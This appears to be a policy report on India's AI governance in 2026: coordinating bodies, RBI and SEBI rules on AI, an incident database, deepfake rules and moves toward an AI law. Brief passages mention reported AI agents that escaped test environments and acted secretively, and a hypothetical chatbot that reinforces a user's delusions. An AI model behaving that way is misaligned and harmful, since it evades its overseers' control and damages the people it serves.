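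MeitY made the February rules without a new act and before the AIGEG existed. The minister who chairs the AIGEG could give some of its guidelines legal force in the same way. But a ministry's rules cannot go further than the act they are made under allows. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a MeitY rule, made under the same act, that would have let a government unit flag online content about the government as false.

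### Who is supposed to do what

MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines leave enforcement with the agencies that already handle it. The table shows the main jobs in the Guidelines and whether each body can compel a company to act.

| Body | Job in the Guidelines | Power to compel companies |
|---|---|---|
| AIGG (now the AIGEG) | Overall policy and coordination | None |
| TPEC and AISI | Briefings and strategic advice | None |
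| MeitY | Lead ministry for adopting and regulating AI | Yes, within the limits of the Information Technology Act |
| Sectoral regulators | Monitor harm, make rules, enforce them and handle complaints in their own fields | Yes, but mostly over the firms they regulate |
| CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team | Cybersecurity analysis and AI-driven disinformation | Yes, for cyber incidents |
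| Bureau of Indian Standards and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Write standards and testing methods | Only if another rule makes a standard compulsory |

CERT-In has stronger powers than any the committee proposed for AI incidents. Since 2022 it has required organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep their system logs for 180 days. A company must therefore tell CERT-In if hackers break into its chatbot, but it has no similar duty if the chatbot gives dangerous advice without being hacked, because the committee wanted reports to the AI incident database to be voluntary.

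The committee also gave regulators non-binding advice on how to use their powers. It said they should deal first with real and present harm, choose the least burdensome tool that works, and avoid compulsory approvals or licences unless necessary. It noted an RBI committee's suggestion that the RBI be "tolerant" of a financial firm's first or one-off AI error, but added that the rule of law was paramount.

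### What regulators have required so far

The RBI issued guidance on 3 December 2026 on how banks, other lenders and credit information companies should manage the risks of the models they use, including AI models. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that a firm remains accountable for a model's results even if it bought the model. The firm should arrange its own independent validation and review the model's risk rating at least once a year. A committee of the board should approve high-risk models, and staff should be able to override an AI system or turn it off.

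The RBI published a draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), in June. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) focused on its demand that a bank be able to shut down a harmful model immediately. The draft also covers more ordinary tools, and even a spreadsheet counts as a model if a bank uses it to set a loan's interest rate. Under the draft, banks that depend on outside AI models should also consider what happens when the developer updates a model and its behaviour changes.

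The guidance is less strict than "kill switch" suggests. In the draft, the RBI used "should" for nearly every requirement, described the guidance as a way to assist firms, and gave its binding directions priority where they conflicted with it. But a bank would be unwise to ignore the guidance, since the RBI inspects banks and can penalise them under the Banking Regulation Act. The RBI has also said that further AI requirements may follow.

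SEBI has made binding rules, though on fewer points. It has required market firms, including stockbrokers, to report their AI systems since 2019, according to a SEBI board paper. In April 2026, the National Stock Exchange asked its members for the latest reports (NSE, *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems*, 2026). Firms that use no AI must declare that too, and the exchange can penalise any firm that misses the deadline, according to Chartered Secretary (2026), a magazine for company secretaries.

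In February 2025 SEBI added a rule that makes a regulated firm "solely responsible" for the AI tools it uses, whether it built or bought them. Lexplosion's *SEBI issues guidelines on AI usage* explains that this responsibility covers data security, the tools' outputs and compliance with the law. The rule applies even if the firm makes little use of AI. SEBI (2026) also told firms in May 2026 to strengthen their defences against AI-driven cyberattacks, for instance by fixing known software flaws immediately.

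As of November 2026, SEBI had not yet issued more detailed rules, 17 months after consulting on them. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, promised compulsory disclosures and human supervision of critical decisions, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026).

The Guidelines' survey of existing rules mentions the insurance regulator's cybersecurity guidelines, which affect AI used to price policies and handle claims, but lists no insurance rule specific to AI. In medicine, the Indian Council of Medical Research's AI guidelines call for bias audits, independent ethics review and a clear division of responsibility between developers and healthcare providers. But the council is a research body and doesn't license hospitals or medical devices.

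The RBI and SEBI have independently reached similar basic rules that make a firm responsible for the AI it buys. Neither has a seat on the AIGEG, and SEBI's rule is older than the Guidelines. This suggests that strong regulators can agree on the basics without a central group. The same may not be true in fields like education, where no regulator has comparable powers over AI products.

### A bank's model refuses loans unfairly

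Suppose a large bank buys a credit model from a software company. The model turns down many women who run small shops, although men with similar incomes and repayment records get loans. Under the RBI's guidance and its June draft, the case could go like this:

1. Before using the model, the bank should validate it independently, whatever the seller has promised. If the bank rates the model as high-risk, the board's risk committee should approve it.
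2. The bank refuses a shopkeeper's application. The June draft would have required the bank to tell customers when AI drives a financial decision, according to DSCI (2026), the industry body with a seat on the TPEC. Without that notice, she may never suspect the model.
3. She complains to the bank, whose complaints system should cover models that affect customers. Its staff can override the model and approve the loan.
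4. If the bank rejects her complaint, she can try the RBI's ombudsman. But the ombudsman may regard a loan refusal as a commercial decision that it should not review.
5. The RBI's inspectors can look for a pattern across all applicants. The bank's contract with the seller should let the regulator audit the model, and the bank should keep records of it for at least ten years after retiring it.
6. If the inspectors find bias, the bank should correct or replace the model. The RBI can order changes under its banking powers. It does not regulate the software company, so the bank would have to recover any losses under its contract.

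The Data Protection Board might also act if the bank had misused personal data and the relevant duties in the data protection act were in force. The AIGEG would not need to be involved in any of this.

The hardest step is deciding whether the refusals are unfair. Suppose the model approves 60 per cent of male applicants and 45 per cent of female ones. Some of that gap may come from differences in income, so inspectors need to compare similar applicants. They also have to decide whether a short credit history is a fair reason to refuse a loan if women are more likely to have one. The June draft asks banks to carry out a "fairness assessment" but sets no measure or limit. The AISI could help by developing a test with the RBI, which could then require banks to use it.

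### A chatbot in a field with no regulator

Suppose an adult starts using a free general-purpose chatbot for company. Over several months, the chatbot encourages a false belief that the user's relatives are plotting against them. The user cuts off contact with those relatives and quits a job. Other users report similar experiences. No Indian regulator is responsible for companionship.

The user could first complain to the company. The Guidelines, which are not binding, recommend that companies have a complaints system. If the company counts as an intermediary, the 2021 rules require it to handle complaints, and the user can appeal to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee. It is unclear whether those rules cover a chatbot that writes its own replies.

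MeitY could argue that the company has no legal immunity because the chatbot wrote the replies. Even if that argument succeeded, the user would still have to show that the replies broke some other law. MeitY can also block online services, but only on grounds such as national security and public order. Its labelling rules would not help because the user already knew that the replies came from AI. CERT-In would have no reason to step in because nobody attacked a computer system.

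Consumer law covers part of the problem. If the company had falsely advertised the chatbot as safe for lonely people, the Central Consumer Protection Authority could order corrective advertising or impose a penalty. A claim for poor service would be harder because the Consumer Protection Act excludes free services.

The AISI could talk to the chatbot as an ordinary user would, measure how often it encouraged delusions, and publish the results. The TPEC could explain to the AIGEG which laws fell short, and the AIGEG could issue a guideline or recommend an amendment. None of these actions would require the company to change anything.

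That leaves the courts, which can act quickly. On 15 April 2026 the Bombay High Court indicated that it would order the removal of deepfakes of the actor Kartik Aaryan, and six days later the Delhi High Court protected another actor, Allu Arjun. Nadkarni sees these cases as a sign that judges are growing comfortable using existing law against AI harms. But a film star can point to copied images and a recognised right to control the commercial use of those images. The chatbot's user would have to prove that the company owed a duty of care and that its product caused the damage, which could take years.

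Several agencies might therefore deal with part of the harm, but none has both a clear duty to investigate the chatbot and the power to make the company fix it. The same gap partly affects regulated fields. The RBI can make a bank stop using a faulty general-purpose model, and SEBI can do the same with a broker, but neither can make the developer fix the model for everyone else.

### Two real tests of coordination

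Copyright shows how hard it is for the government to take a single position on AI. In April 2025 the commerce ministry's industry department set up its own committee on AI and copyright. MeitY's drafting committee chose to wait for that committee's recommendations, though it suggested an approach that would let developers mine text and data while protecting copyright holders. The commerce ministry committee's first paper, completed in December 2025, instead proposed a compulsory licence under which developers would pay royalties.

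The second paper, on copyright in AI-generated works, was supposed to follow in two months. The committee had still not prepared it in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for training its models on ANI's reports, and in July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to grant an injunction before trial. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call this the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright. The court found that developing such models would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court also differed from the commerce ministry's paper.

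ANI appealed, arguing that India allows only "fair dealing" (use for purposes listed in the Copyright Act), not the broader American "fair use". In September the court asked OpenAI to reply, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

An Indian start-up training a model in late 2026 therefore couldn't tell whether it would eventually owe royalties. The AIGEG is supposed to settle this kind of disagreement between ministries. The delay began before the AIGEG existed, so the group isn't to blame for the missed deadline. But it had almost six months to act before the October report, and there is no public sign that it intervened. The commerce ministry has no seat on the group.

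On 7 July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke for India at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he cited the Guidelines as an example of inclusive growth "without stifling innovation" and said that poorer countries needed more capacity before they could take a meaningful part in AI governance.

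The foreign ministry has no seat on the AIGEG, but its speech matched MeitY's published policy. That was an easy test, since any official can quote a public document. A better test would be a negotiation in which India had to choose between, for example, accepting outside safety tests and protecting its own developers, because the foreign ministry and MeitY might then want different things.

### Coordination or a regulator?

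The drafting committee is the main defender of coordination without enforcement powers. It thought regulators should act in the fields they know, and that voluntary measures could adapt quickly to new risks. It also thought experience with these measures would provide evidence for binding rules, which regulators could enforce later. The loan case supports relying on existing regulators. The RBI already understands credit and inspects banks, so a separate AI regulator would duplicate much of its work and compete with it for scarce experts.

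The chatbot case is the best reply, because the committee's plan depends on each field having a regulator. Voluntary measures also produce good evidence only if companies report their failures, and a company that expects bad publicity has a reason not to report them.

Few people in India have made a detailed public case for a statutory AI regulator. The Indian School of Business contributor and Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured both wanted an independent body that could compel companies to act, and the Internet Freedom Foundation's complaint about the missing legal mandate is consistent with that position. Such a regulator could investigate the chatbot without the company's permission, and MeitY could not abolish the regulator with a memorandum.

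The Internet Governance Project objects that a general AI law would lump very different products together. The same objection applies to a general AI regulator, since an agency that supervised both medical scanners and trading algorithms might supervise neither well. A statute also doesn't guarantee independence. The government appoints the members of the Data Protection Board, even though Parliament created the board by law.

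These objections are strong against a regulator for all AI but much weaker against one with a narrower job. Parliament could leave banks to the RBI and brokers to SEBI, and give one body authority over general-purpose AI where no other regulator can act. That body would need the power to demand information, require reports of serious incidents and order a developer to fix a dangerous product. The government could raise this option in its planned consultation on an AI law, although the Hindustan Times reports that the consultation paper is running late.

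A new regulator with a narrow remit would still need another body to coordinate its work with existing regulators. If a bank's customer-service chatbot encouraged a customer's delusions, the RBI and the new regulator could each reasonably expect the other to act. The AIGEG could decide which of them takes the case, preferably at a meeting with both.

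## What had been delivered by December 2026?

The Guidelines list eleven short-term tasks. By early December 2026 the government had clearly finished two by setting up the AIGEG and the TPEC. Work on most of the others had begun, though much of it started before the Guidelines or came from agencies that already existed. There is no public record of either new body meeting, making a decision or publishing advice.

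### A plan without dates

The tasks come from the Action Plan, the third part of MeitY's Guidelines, which sorts them into short, medium and long term. The plan does not define how long each phase lasts, so strictly speaking MeitY cannot be late with any task. Nor does it name a ministry responsible for each one. It lists expected results, but some would be hard to measure, such as a "culture of voluntary industry compliance".

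The Guidelines' only time limit is in the chapter on accountability, where the committee wrote that MeitY "may" publish a compliance schedule "in the next 9-12 months". The schedule would cover the committee's suggestions for holding companies to their voluntary promises. For example, companies could publish the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or pay an auditor to check their claims, and parliamentary committees could question them about their progress.

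The Guidelines said that MeitY "may" publish a schedule in 9 to 12 months. Counted from their publication, that period ran from 5 August to 5 November 2026. The sentence could also mean that companies would have 9 to 12 months to comply. It is unclear whether MeitY published a schedule, but the Guidelines did not commit it to doing so.

A schedule would have been useful because the Guidelines contain little else that companies can be held to. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, MeitY's minister of state, told the upper house of Parliament that the Guidelines did not introduce new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits or appeals (Press Information Bureau, 2025). With a schedule, a journalist could at least have checked whether a company had published its risk report by the date MeitY suggested.

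### The eleven short-term tasks

In the table, "unconfirmed" means there is no firm evidence either way. MeitY could have finished such a task in an internal paper or a little-noticed circular.

| Task | Status in early December 2026 | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the coordinating group | Done | 13 April 2026 | MeitY's order creating the AIGEG |
| Set up the expert committee | Done | 13 April 2026 | MeitY's order creating the TPEC |
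| India-specific risk framework | Unconfirmed | None known | The AIGEG's "deploy, pilot, defer" list is a separate task |
| Legal gap analysis | Begun for copyright | Since April 2025 | The commerce ministry's committee; a wider review is unconfirmed |
| Voluntary commitments | Begun | February 2026 | Companies' pledges at the AI Impact Summit |
| Master circular on applicable law | Unconfirmed | None known | The Guidelines' annexes cover some of the same ground |
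| Groundwork for incident database and complaints | Begun | Date unclear | A draft telecom standard for the database |
| Liability rules | Begun in finance | February 2025 and December 2026 | SEBI's rule and the RBI's guidance |
| Access to computing, data and models | Begun before the Guidelines | By August 2025 | More than 38,000 subsidised processors and 1,500 shared datasets |
| Public awareness and training | Begun before the Guidelines | By November 2025 | Courses and fellowships for students; training for regulators is unconfirmed |
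| Safety tools | Begun before the Guidelines | Latest projects chosen in October 2025 | 13 research projects, without published results |

The two finished tasks were among the easiest, since each needed only a short order. MeitY still took just over five months to issue the two orders. That wait was reasonable for a group that includes officials from several parts of the government, but long for a six-member expert committee.

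The master circular should not be difficult to write either. The committee had already written one annex listing the Indian laws that apply to AI and another matching them to particular harms. MeitY would mostly need to update these, add the regulators' newer rules and explain them in language a small company could follow.

There was some progress on voluntary commitments at the February summit, where Indian and foreign AI companies agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. The statistics could help the AIGEG with its work on jobs. But the committee had also wanted companies to report on the risks of their systems, and it suggested rewards, such as government certification or access to a regulatory sandbox, for firms that adopted voluntary safeguards. It is unclear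 whether any company has received one.

### A risk framework that needs evidence first

The committee wanted a way to classify AI systems by risk, taking account of India's social, economic and cultural conditions. Low-risk systems might need only a transparency report and a complaints procedure, while risky ones in fields such as health or finance might need more safeguards.

For example, a chatbot that advises cotton farmers on pesticides might count as low-risk in a country where most farmers can call an agronomist. In a district where farmers have few other advisers and are already in debt, one wrong dose could ruin a family, so an Indian framework might require the developer to test the chatbot with local farmers before releasing it.

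The committee's six kinds of risk, such as bias and malicious use, are a starting point, but they don't show developers how much care each product needs. For example, bias in a music app and bias in a hiring tool fall into the same category.

The Action Plan also makes the framework a short-term task, but the incident database is not due to start operating until the medium term. The committee wanted the framework to be based on evidence of real harm in India, which the database was supposed to supply. The government could still write a first version from court cases, cybercrime complaints and foreign incident records, then revise it once Indian reports arrive.

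Liability rules face a similar problem. The committee wanted clear rules in the short term, but it also thought the Information Technology Act needed amending to settle who is liable, and the plan leaves legal amendments to the medium term. Under the committee's approach, responsibility would depend on what a company does, the risk it could foresee and the care it took. In the meantime, the RBI and SEBI can deal only with the firms they supervise, and cannot settle how developers and their customers should share liability across all industries.

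### How the incident database is meant to work

The database would be federated, meaning that records would stay in many smaller databases and a national system could search all of them. A regulator or another authorised organisation would run each smaller database. All the databases would use the same format, so a search for one type of failure would find it in every sector.

If a telecom company's AI spam filter started blocking a hospital's calls to its patients, the company would report this to a telecom database, recording what the system does, what went wrong, how many people it affected and what the company did about it. A bank might report to a financial database that its fraud filter had cut off calls to customers. An analyst using the national system could then find that both filters came from the same supplier.

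The committee wanted reports to feed into an analysis of threats that would help policymakers spot patterns and strengthen oversight. In this case, the telecom department could warn other companies that use the supplier, and the AISI could test the filter.

Incident reporting works only if companies admit their failures, so the committee wanted reports to be confidential and companies to be able to make them "without the threat of penalties". It did not specify whether a company that filed a report could still be fined if the incident itself broke the law. Full immunity would attract more reports, but it could let a careless company escape punishment by confessing. A sensible compromise would be to protect the report itself but let regulators investigate using other evidence.

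Individuals could also report incidents, but the committee wanted to keep the database separate from companies' complaints systems because the two have different purposes. A patient who missed an operation because of the spam filter wants an apology or compensation, which a database entry does not provide.

The Guidelines contain two definitions of an AI incident. The chapter on risk uses one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which requires the development, use or malfunction of an AI system to lead to actual harm. With this definition, the database would miss a case in which an AI system nearly shut down a power station before an engineer stopped it. The glossary's definition includes malfunctions and unpredictable behaviour that could "potentially" cause harm, but it might not cover a deepfake tool that worked as its owner, a fraudster, intended. MeitY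 should combine the two definitions before anyone starts counting incidents.

The committee also wanted the database to hold classified intelligence, for instance about cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns that use AI. This would help security agencies but make the database harder to open to researchers. The database would need separate levels of access, and companies might hesitate to share a confidential report if they did not know which agencies could read it.

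The best sign of progress is a draft standard for recording AI incidents in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure, written by the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the telecom department's standards body. It would supply the common format the committee wanted, at least for those fields. It is unclear whether the centre has adopted the standard or any company uses it. The national database would also need an organisation to run it, and there is no confirmation that the government has chosen one.

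Even a successful database would need careful interpretation. If reports doubled in a year, AI might have become more dangerous, or companies might have become more willing to report. Data on how many organisations use each type of system would help distinguish between these explanations.

### What the AIGEG and the TPEC have produced

By early December, almost eight months after MeitY created the AIGEG, the press had not reported a meeting of the group. As far as is publicly known, the group had not published its ten-year roadmap, its "deploy, pilot, defer" list or an assessment of AI's effects on jobs. No published advice from the TPEC was publicly known either, although Tech Observer wrote in April that the order made that committee operational immediately.

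This is weaker evidence of inactivity than it may seem, because a minister's answer to a parliamentary question might mention a meeting that the press missed. But the AIGEG is supposed to prepare the roadmap with industry, so at least some of that work should be publicly visible.

Eight months was a short time to produce a ten-year roadmap, but the AIGEG could realistically have published a provisional list of five or six AI uses. The list would have shown companies how the group applied its four tests and given trade unions something to dispute.

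Existing agencies left a clearer record. On 26 April CERT-In issued an advisory on cyberattacks that use frontier AI. It also issued a blueprint for protecting digital infrastructure from attackers who use AI to exploit software flaws, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Use of AI in Financial Regulation* (2026), an answer to the lower house of Parliament. According to the same answer, the Indian Banks' Association regularly meets its member banks to discuss AI-driven threats. Briefing the government on new AI capabilities is one of the TPEC's main jobs, but CERT-In could warn organisations directly because it already had staff and a mandate.

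### What officials promised in April

On 29 April, about two weeks after the order, Aryan reported that senior officials expected the AIGEG to work on a legal framework that would cover all AI companies operating or offering services in India. One official said companies offering AI tools "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws". This went further than many people expected. In May the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) still described the AIGEG as consistent with the government's preference for coordination without a dedicated AI law.

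The legal framework is the only promise that has visibly progressed, though slowly. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that a consultation paper on AI regulation would appear within a month, but on 6 December the Hindustan Times reported that it had been delayed. It isn't clear how much the AIGEG contributed to the paper.

The officials also expected regulatory sandboxes. The Guidelines suggest giving companies in a sandbox some legal immunity if they publish what they tested, which safeguards they used and what risks they saw. MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that India's insurance regulator had already introduced a sandbox in 2019. No AI sandbox is confirmed to have been set up at the AIGEG's request.

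It is too early to judge whether a few well-funded uses of AI will produce results within 12 to 18 months, as promised. Counted from Aryan's report, that means between April and October 2027. The AIGEG would first have to persuade the IndiaAI Mission or other ministries to redirect their money. No list of chosen projects is publicly known, and a hospital project that started in December 2026 would have 10 months to show results by October 2027.

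The officials also promised consultations to identify the kinds of work AI was likely to affect, so that the government could plan retraining. No report of such a consultation had appeared by early December. This promise should have been easier to keep, because the AIGEG could have begun by asking call centres and software companies which tasks they had already automated.

### Deepfakes as a test

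The drafting committee described deepfakes as a growing menace that required "immediate action". It wanted the coordinating group, with the TPEC's help, to review India's rules on content authentication, which means establishing whether AI made or altered a piece of content. The group would then recommend technical or legal measures to MeitY and other agencies. The committee also wanted a separate panel of experts from government, industry, universities and standards bodies to develop global standards.

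MeitY regulated AI-generated content without waiting for either. It published draft rules on 22 October 2025, two weeks before it released the Guidelines. It issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February, almost two months before MeitY created the AIGEG.

The rules cover realistic audio, images and video that people could mistake for a real person or event. Services that let users make such content must label it clearly and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent record in the file to help trace its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and use technical tools to check the answer. MeitY dropped the draft's proposal that visual labels cover at least 10 per cent of the image. The final rules also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government order.

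Because these duties are now part of MeitY's IT Rules of 2021, a platform that ignores them risks liability for deepfakes on its site. This gives platforms a much stronger incentive to comply than the AIGEG could create by itself.

Suppose someone uses a popular app to make a fake video of a local candidate insulting voters. The app adds a visible label and an embedded record. The user crops out the label, records the screen to remove the embedded record, and uploads the new file to a large platform, claiming it is real. The platform's detection tools then have to catch it. If the user had instead made the video at home with a freely available model, it might never have had a label.

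The committee knew about this weakness and warned that malicious users could bypass tools such as watermarks and C2PA, an industry standard for attaching information about a file's origin and editing history. It also warned that tracing content to its source could threaten privacy, for example by exposing the maker of a satirical video about a politician. A review by the AIGEG and the TPEC could have examined these questions before MeitY wrote its rules.

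MeitY was right to act quickly, because victims of fake sexual images could not wait for a new committee. The review would still be useful now, but there is no public sign that the AIGEG has started it. The group could ask the largest platforms how often their detectors miss fakes or wrongly label real footage, and the AISI could test those detectors on Indian languages.

The AIGEG also had an early opportunity to comment on further changes. In March, MeitY proposed requiring platforms to obey its directives, advisories and guidelines on carrying out the IT Rules, according to Inc42's *Centre Sets Up AI Governance Body To Align Policy Across Ministries*. Inc42 lists the three-hour removal limit among the March proposals, although the February rules already contained it. MeitY extended the comment deadline from 12 to 29 April, about two weeks after the AIGEG was created. In July, AZB & Partners'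 *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) still listed the proposal as a draft.

If MeitY adopts that proposal and the AIGEG then recommends a way to check labels, MeitY could issue the recommendation as an advisory that platforms would have to follow. This would give the group more influence but no new powers. But MeitY could also issue binding advisories without consulting the group, so the change would strengthen the ministry more than it would improve coordination.

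The February rules have not settled the issue of deepfakes. On 8 October, Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and said they would be a major focus of the planned consultation, according to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

### A handbook for sharing training data

On 31 October 2026, S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The handbook follows up on the Guidelines' idea of building legal requirements into the software that handles people's data.

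DEPA began in finance, where a person who wants a loan can let a lender see six months of bank statements for that purpose only. A digital "consent token" records the permission, and the software shares only the data it covers.

Training an AI model is harder, because a developer may need records from thousands of people. Suppose three hospitals want to help a start-up build a model that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. In the version of DEPA for training that the think tank iSPIRT has promoted, the hospitals would agree on terms with the start-up and place encrypted data in a secure computing environment. The start-up would train its model there and take away the model but not the X-rays. The software could also add random noise during training, which makes it harder to work out from the finished model whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the data.

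The committee acknowledged that privacy protection can make a model less accurate, which in this case could mean missed infections. It also acknowledged that DEPA does little to control what happens after training. The start-up could protect every patient's records perfectly and still produce a model that works badly for women or for people X-rayed on older machines. The committee therefore wanted bias audits, transparency requirements and rules for sensitive uses alongside DEPA.

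iSPIRT helped to develop DEPA, and its co-founder Sharad Sharma sat on the drafting committee. That gave the committee first-hand knowledge of the system but also a member with an interest in its success, so an independent trial would be worth having. Hospitals could train the same model with and without DEPA's protections, then compare the cost, the accuracy and how easily an attacker could recover information about patients.

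## Why did the government start preparing an AI law, and what could it change for these bodies?

In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need an AI law. By October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wanted one. He and S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, have mostly cited deepfakes, cyberattacks and the age of the Information Technology Act as reasons, and neither is known to have tied the change to a particular incident. A law could give the AISI powers it needs, but no publicly known plan for the law mentions the AISI, the AIGEG or the TPEC.

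### Ten months from "no" to "yes"

Vaishnaw had never ruled out legislation. In September 2025, two months before MeitY published the Guidelines, he said that the parts of the framework needed for citizens' safety could become law over time, according to The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025). But in October he said that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law", according to NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025). Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI* reports a speech in which he said that Europe prefers laws and regulatory bodies, but that when innovation and regulation conflict, "we consciously tilt towards innovation".

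On 19 December the government told the upper house that it could rely on existing laws and sectoral regulators and did not need a single law for all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The first sign of a change came in late April 2026, when unnamed officials told Aryan that the AIGEG would push for a unified legal framework with limits on AI products. One official argued that the existing rules dealt with internet companies, and that AI posed different problems.

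Vaishnaw made a similar argument publicly in June. He said "there is a requirement for a new law" because AI had changed the world since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026). He added that he was discussing it with industry. Nadkarni thought this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position, but that the new provisions might simply become part of a planned overhaul of the act.

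Krishnan was more cautious. Kumar (2026) reports in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that on 3 July he defended the existing laws, under which MeitY had made new rules to address its initial concerns. But he also said that "we may need to make a new law" and that the time for one "is getting right". Six days later he announced that drafting would begin.

On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, quotes him saying it would "form the basis for the regulations on AI". That left open whether MeitY would write more rules under existing acts or ask Parliament for a new one. But on 23 October he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, according to Hindustan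 Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026), and promised the paper in the "coming weeks". The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, when the Hindustan Times reported the delay.

### The reasons officials gave

Deepfakes come up most often. On 8 October, Vaishnaw said they were improving so quickly that people increasingly struggled to tell them from real content, according to The New Indian Express. The problem is real, but it is a fairly weak argument for a new law because MeitY had brought detailed rules on AI-generated content into force only eight months earlier. Neither the minister nor his ministry has published evidence that those rules are failing.

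Vaishnaw also listed cybersecurity and "psychological disorders" among the harms the paper would address. Psychological harm is a better reason to legislate than cybersecurity, because no Indian regulator is clearly responsible when a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions.

The government was also worried about the most capable foreign models. Nadkarni reports that in early June the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved reviews of their vulnerability to cyberattacks that use frontier AI. An RBI deputy governor said the government was discussing "Mythos-class" models, those comparable to Anthropic's Mythos, with the RBI and in a forum of several regulators. Within days of that statement, Vaishnaw called for a new law. The timing makes a connection plausible, but neither official is reported to have said the two were linked.

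EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not explain what had prompted the government's shift towards an AI law. Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a report in Telugu whose title means "A law to control AI?", puts his speech of 23 October in the context of the AI agents that escaped from test environments and were in the news in September. It mentions models that break their limits and act secretively, and AI company leaders who have themselves asked for laws. Vaishnaw said in the speech that AI must always remain under human control, but it was the newspaper that linked the speech to those models.

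The ministry's first response to the agents was quite relaxed. On 21 September, unnamed ministry sources said that India had no reason to slow down and that companies already had to report such events as cyber incidents, according to Business Standard's *It Ministry* (2026). They also said the ministry was tightening the rules on what companies must report and how quickly. Seventeen days later, Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper.

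MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The Hindustan Times reported this in the context of global concerns about AI and encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages. Rewriting a paper is reasonable if a new model changes the risks, but new models appear so often that this excuse for delay will always be available. A short paper asking about the powers and duties of institutions would become outdated much more slowly than one about particular models.

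### Who is writing the paper?

Vaishnaw said he would "request the department", evidently MeitY, to produce the paper (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). By early December, no public statement had given the AIGEG, the TPEC or the AISI any part in writing it. In an August column on the planned law, Nadkarni described all three bodies but mentioned no role for them in the drafting.

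Vaishnaw and Krishnan lead the AIGEG and the TPEC, so they could easily have asked either body for advice in private. But a minister who chairs a committee consults it only by raising the matter with its other members. A discussion in the AIGEG would let its members from outside MeitY question the plan before the public saw it.

In April, officials expected the AIGEG to lead the push for a legal framework, and the group's official tasks include studying gaps in the law. If the group had no part in the paper, MeitY has bypassed its own coordinating body on the largest question it has faced. MeitY could clarify whether the group was involved by stating in the paper whom it consulted.

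### A reversal, or the same path taken faster?

The Guidelines opposed a separate AI law only "at this stage". They left new laws for the long term, after a search for legal gaps, evidence of harm and amendments to existing acts. Vaishnaw called for a new law seven months after the Guidelines appeared.

There is fairly good evidence of gaps in existing law. During the summer session of Parliament, Manish Tewari, a member of the lower house, asked whether chatbots count as "intermediaries", which would protect their operators from liability for some content. According to Nadkarni, Jitin Prasada, MeitY's minister of state, replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply. That may be correct, but a start-up could not use it to decide whether it needs insurance. Parliament could settle the question by amending the Information Technology Act, without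 passing a separate AI law.

There is less evidence of harm, because the national incident database that was supposed to supply it is not known to be running. Nadkarni cites a 2026 IBM report, in which IBM classified 26 per cent of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated. The average breach cost an Indian organisation ₹255 million, almost 16 per cent more than the year before. However, IBM sells security products, and its figures cover only data breaches and don't show how many of those a law would have prevented.

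On balance, the government is following the Guidelines' path faster than planned and skipping some steps. Calling this a reversal would be too strong, given what Vaishnaw said in September 2025 and the words "at this stage". His emphasis has changed more than his principles. On 23 October he said human safety must have the highest priority, according to Andhrajyothy, whereas the Guidelines generally put innovation ahead of restraint. The law would be a reversal if it replaced the sectoral regulators with a single AI regulator, but nobody in the government is known to have proposed that.

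### What people want from the law

Vaishnaw has said more about the subjects the paper will cover than about specific rules. Besides safety, it is supposed to cover skills and ways to ensure nobody is left behind. He wants a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal duties with technical tools, as the February rules on deepfakes already do. EconoTimes reports that on 23 October he named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but set out no obligations for them. He also urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating AI.

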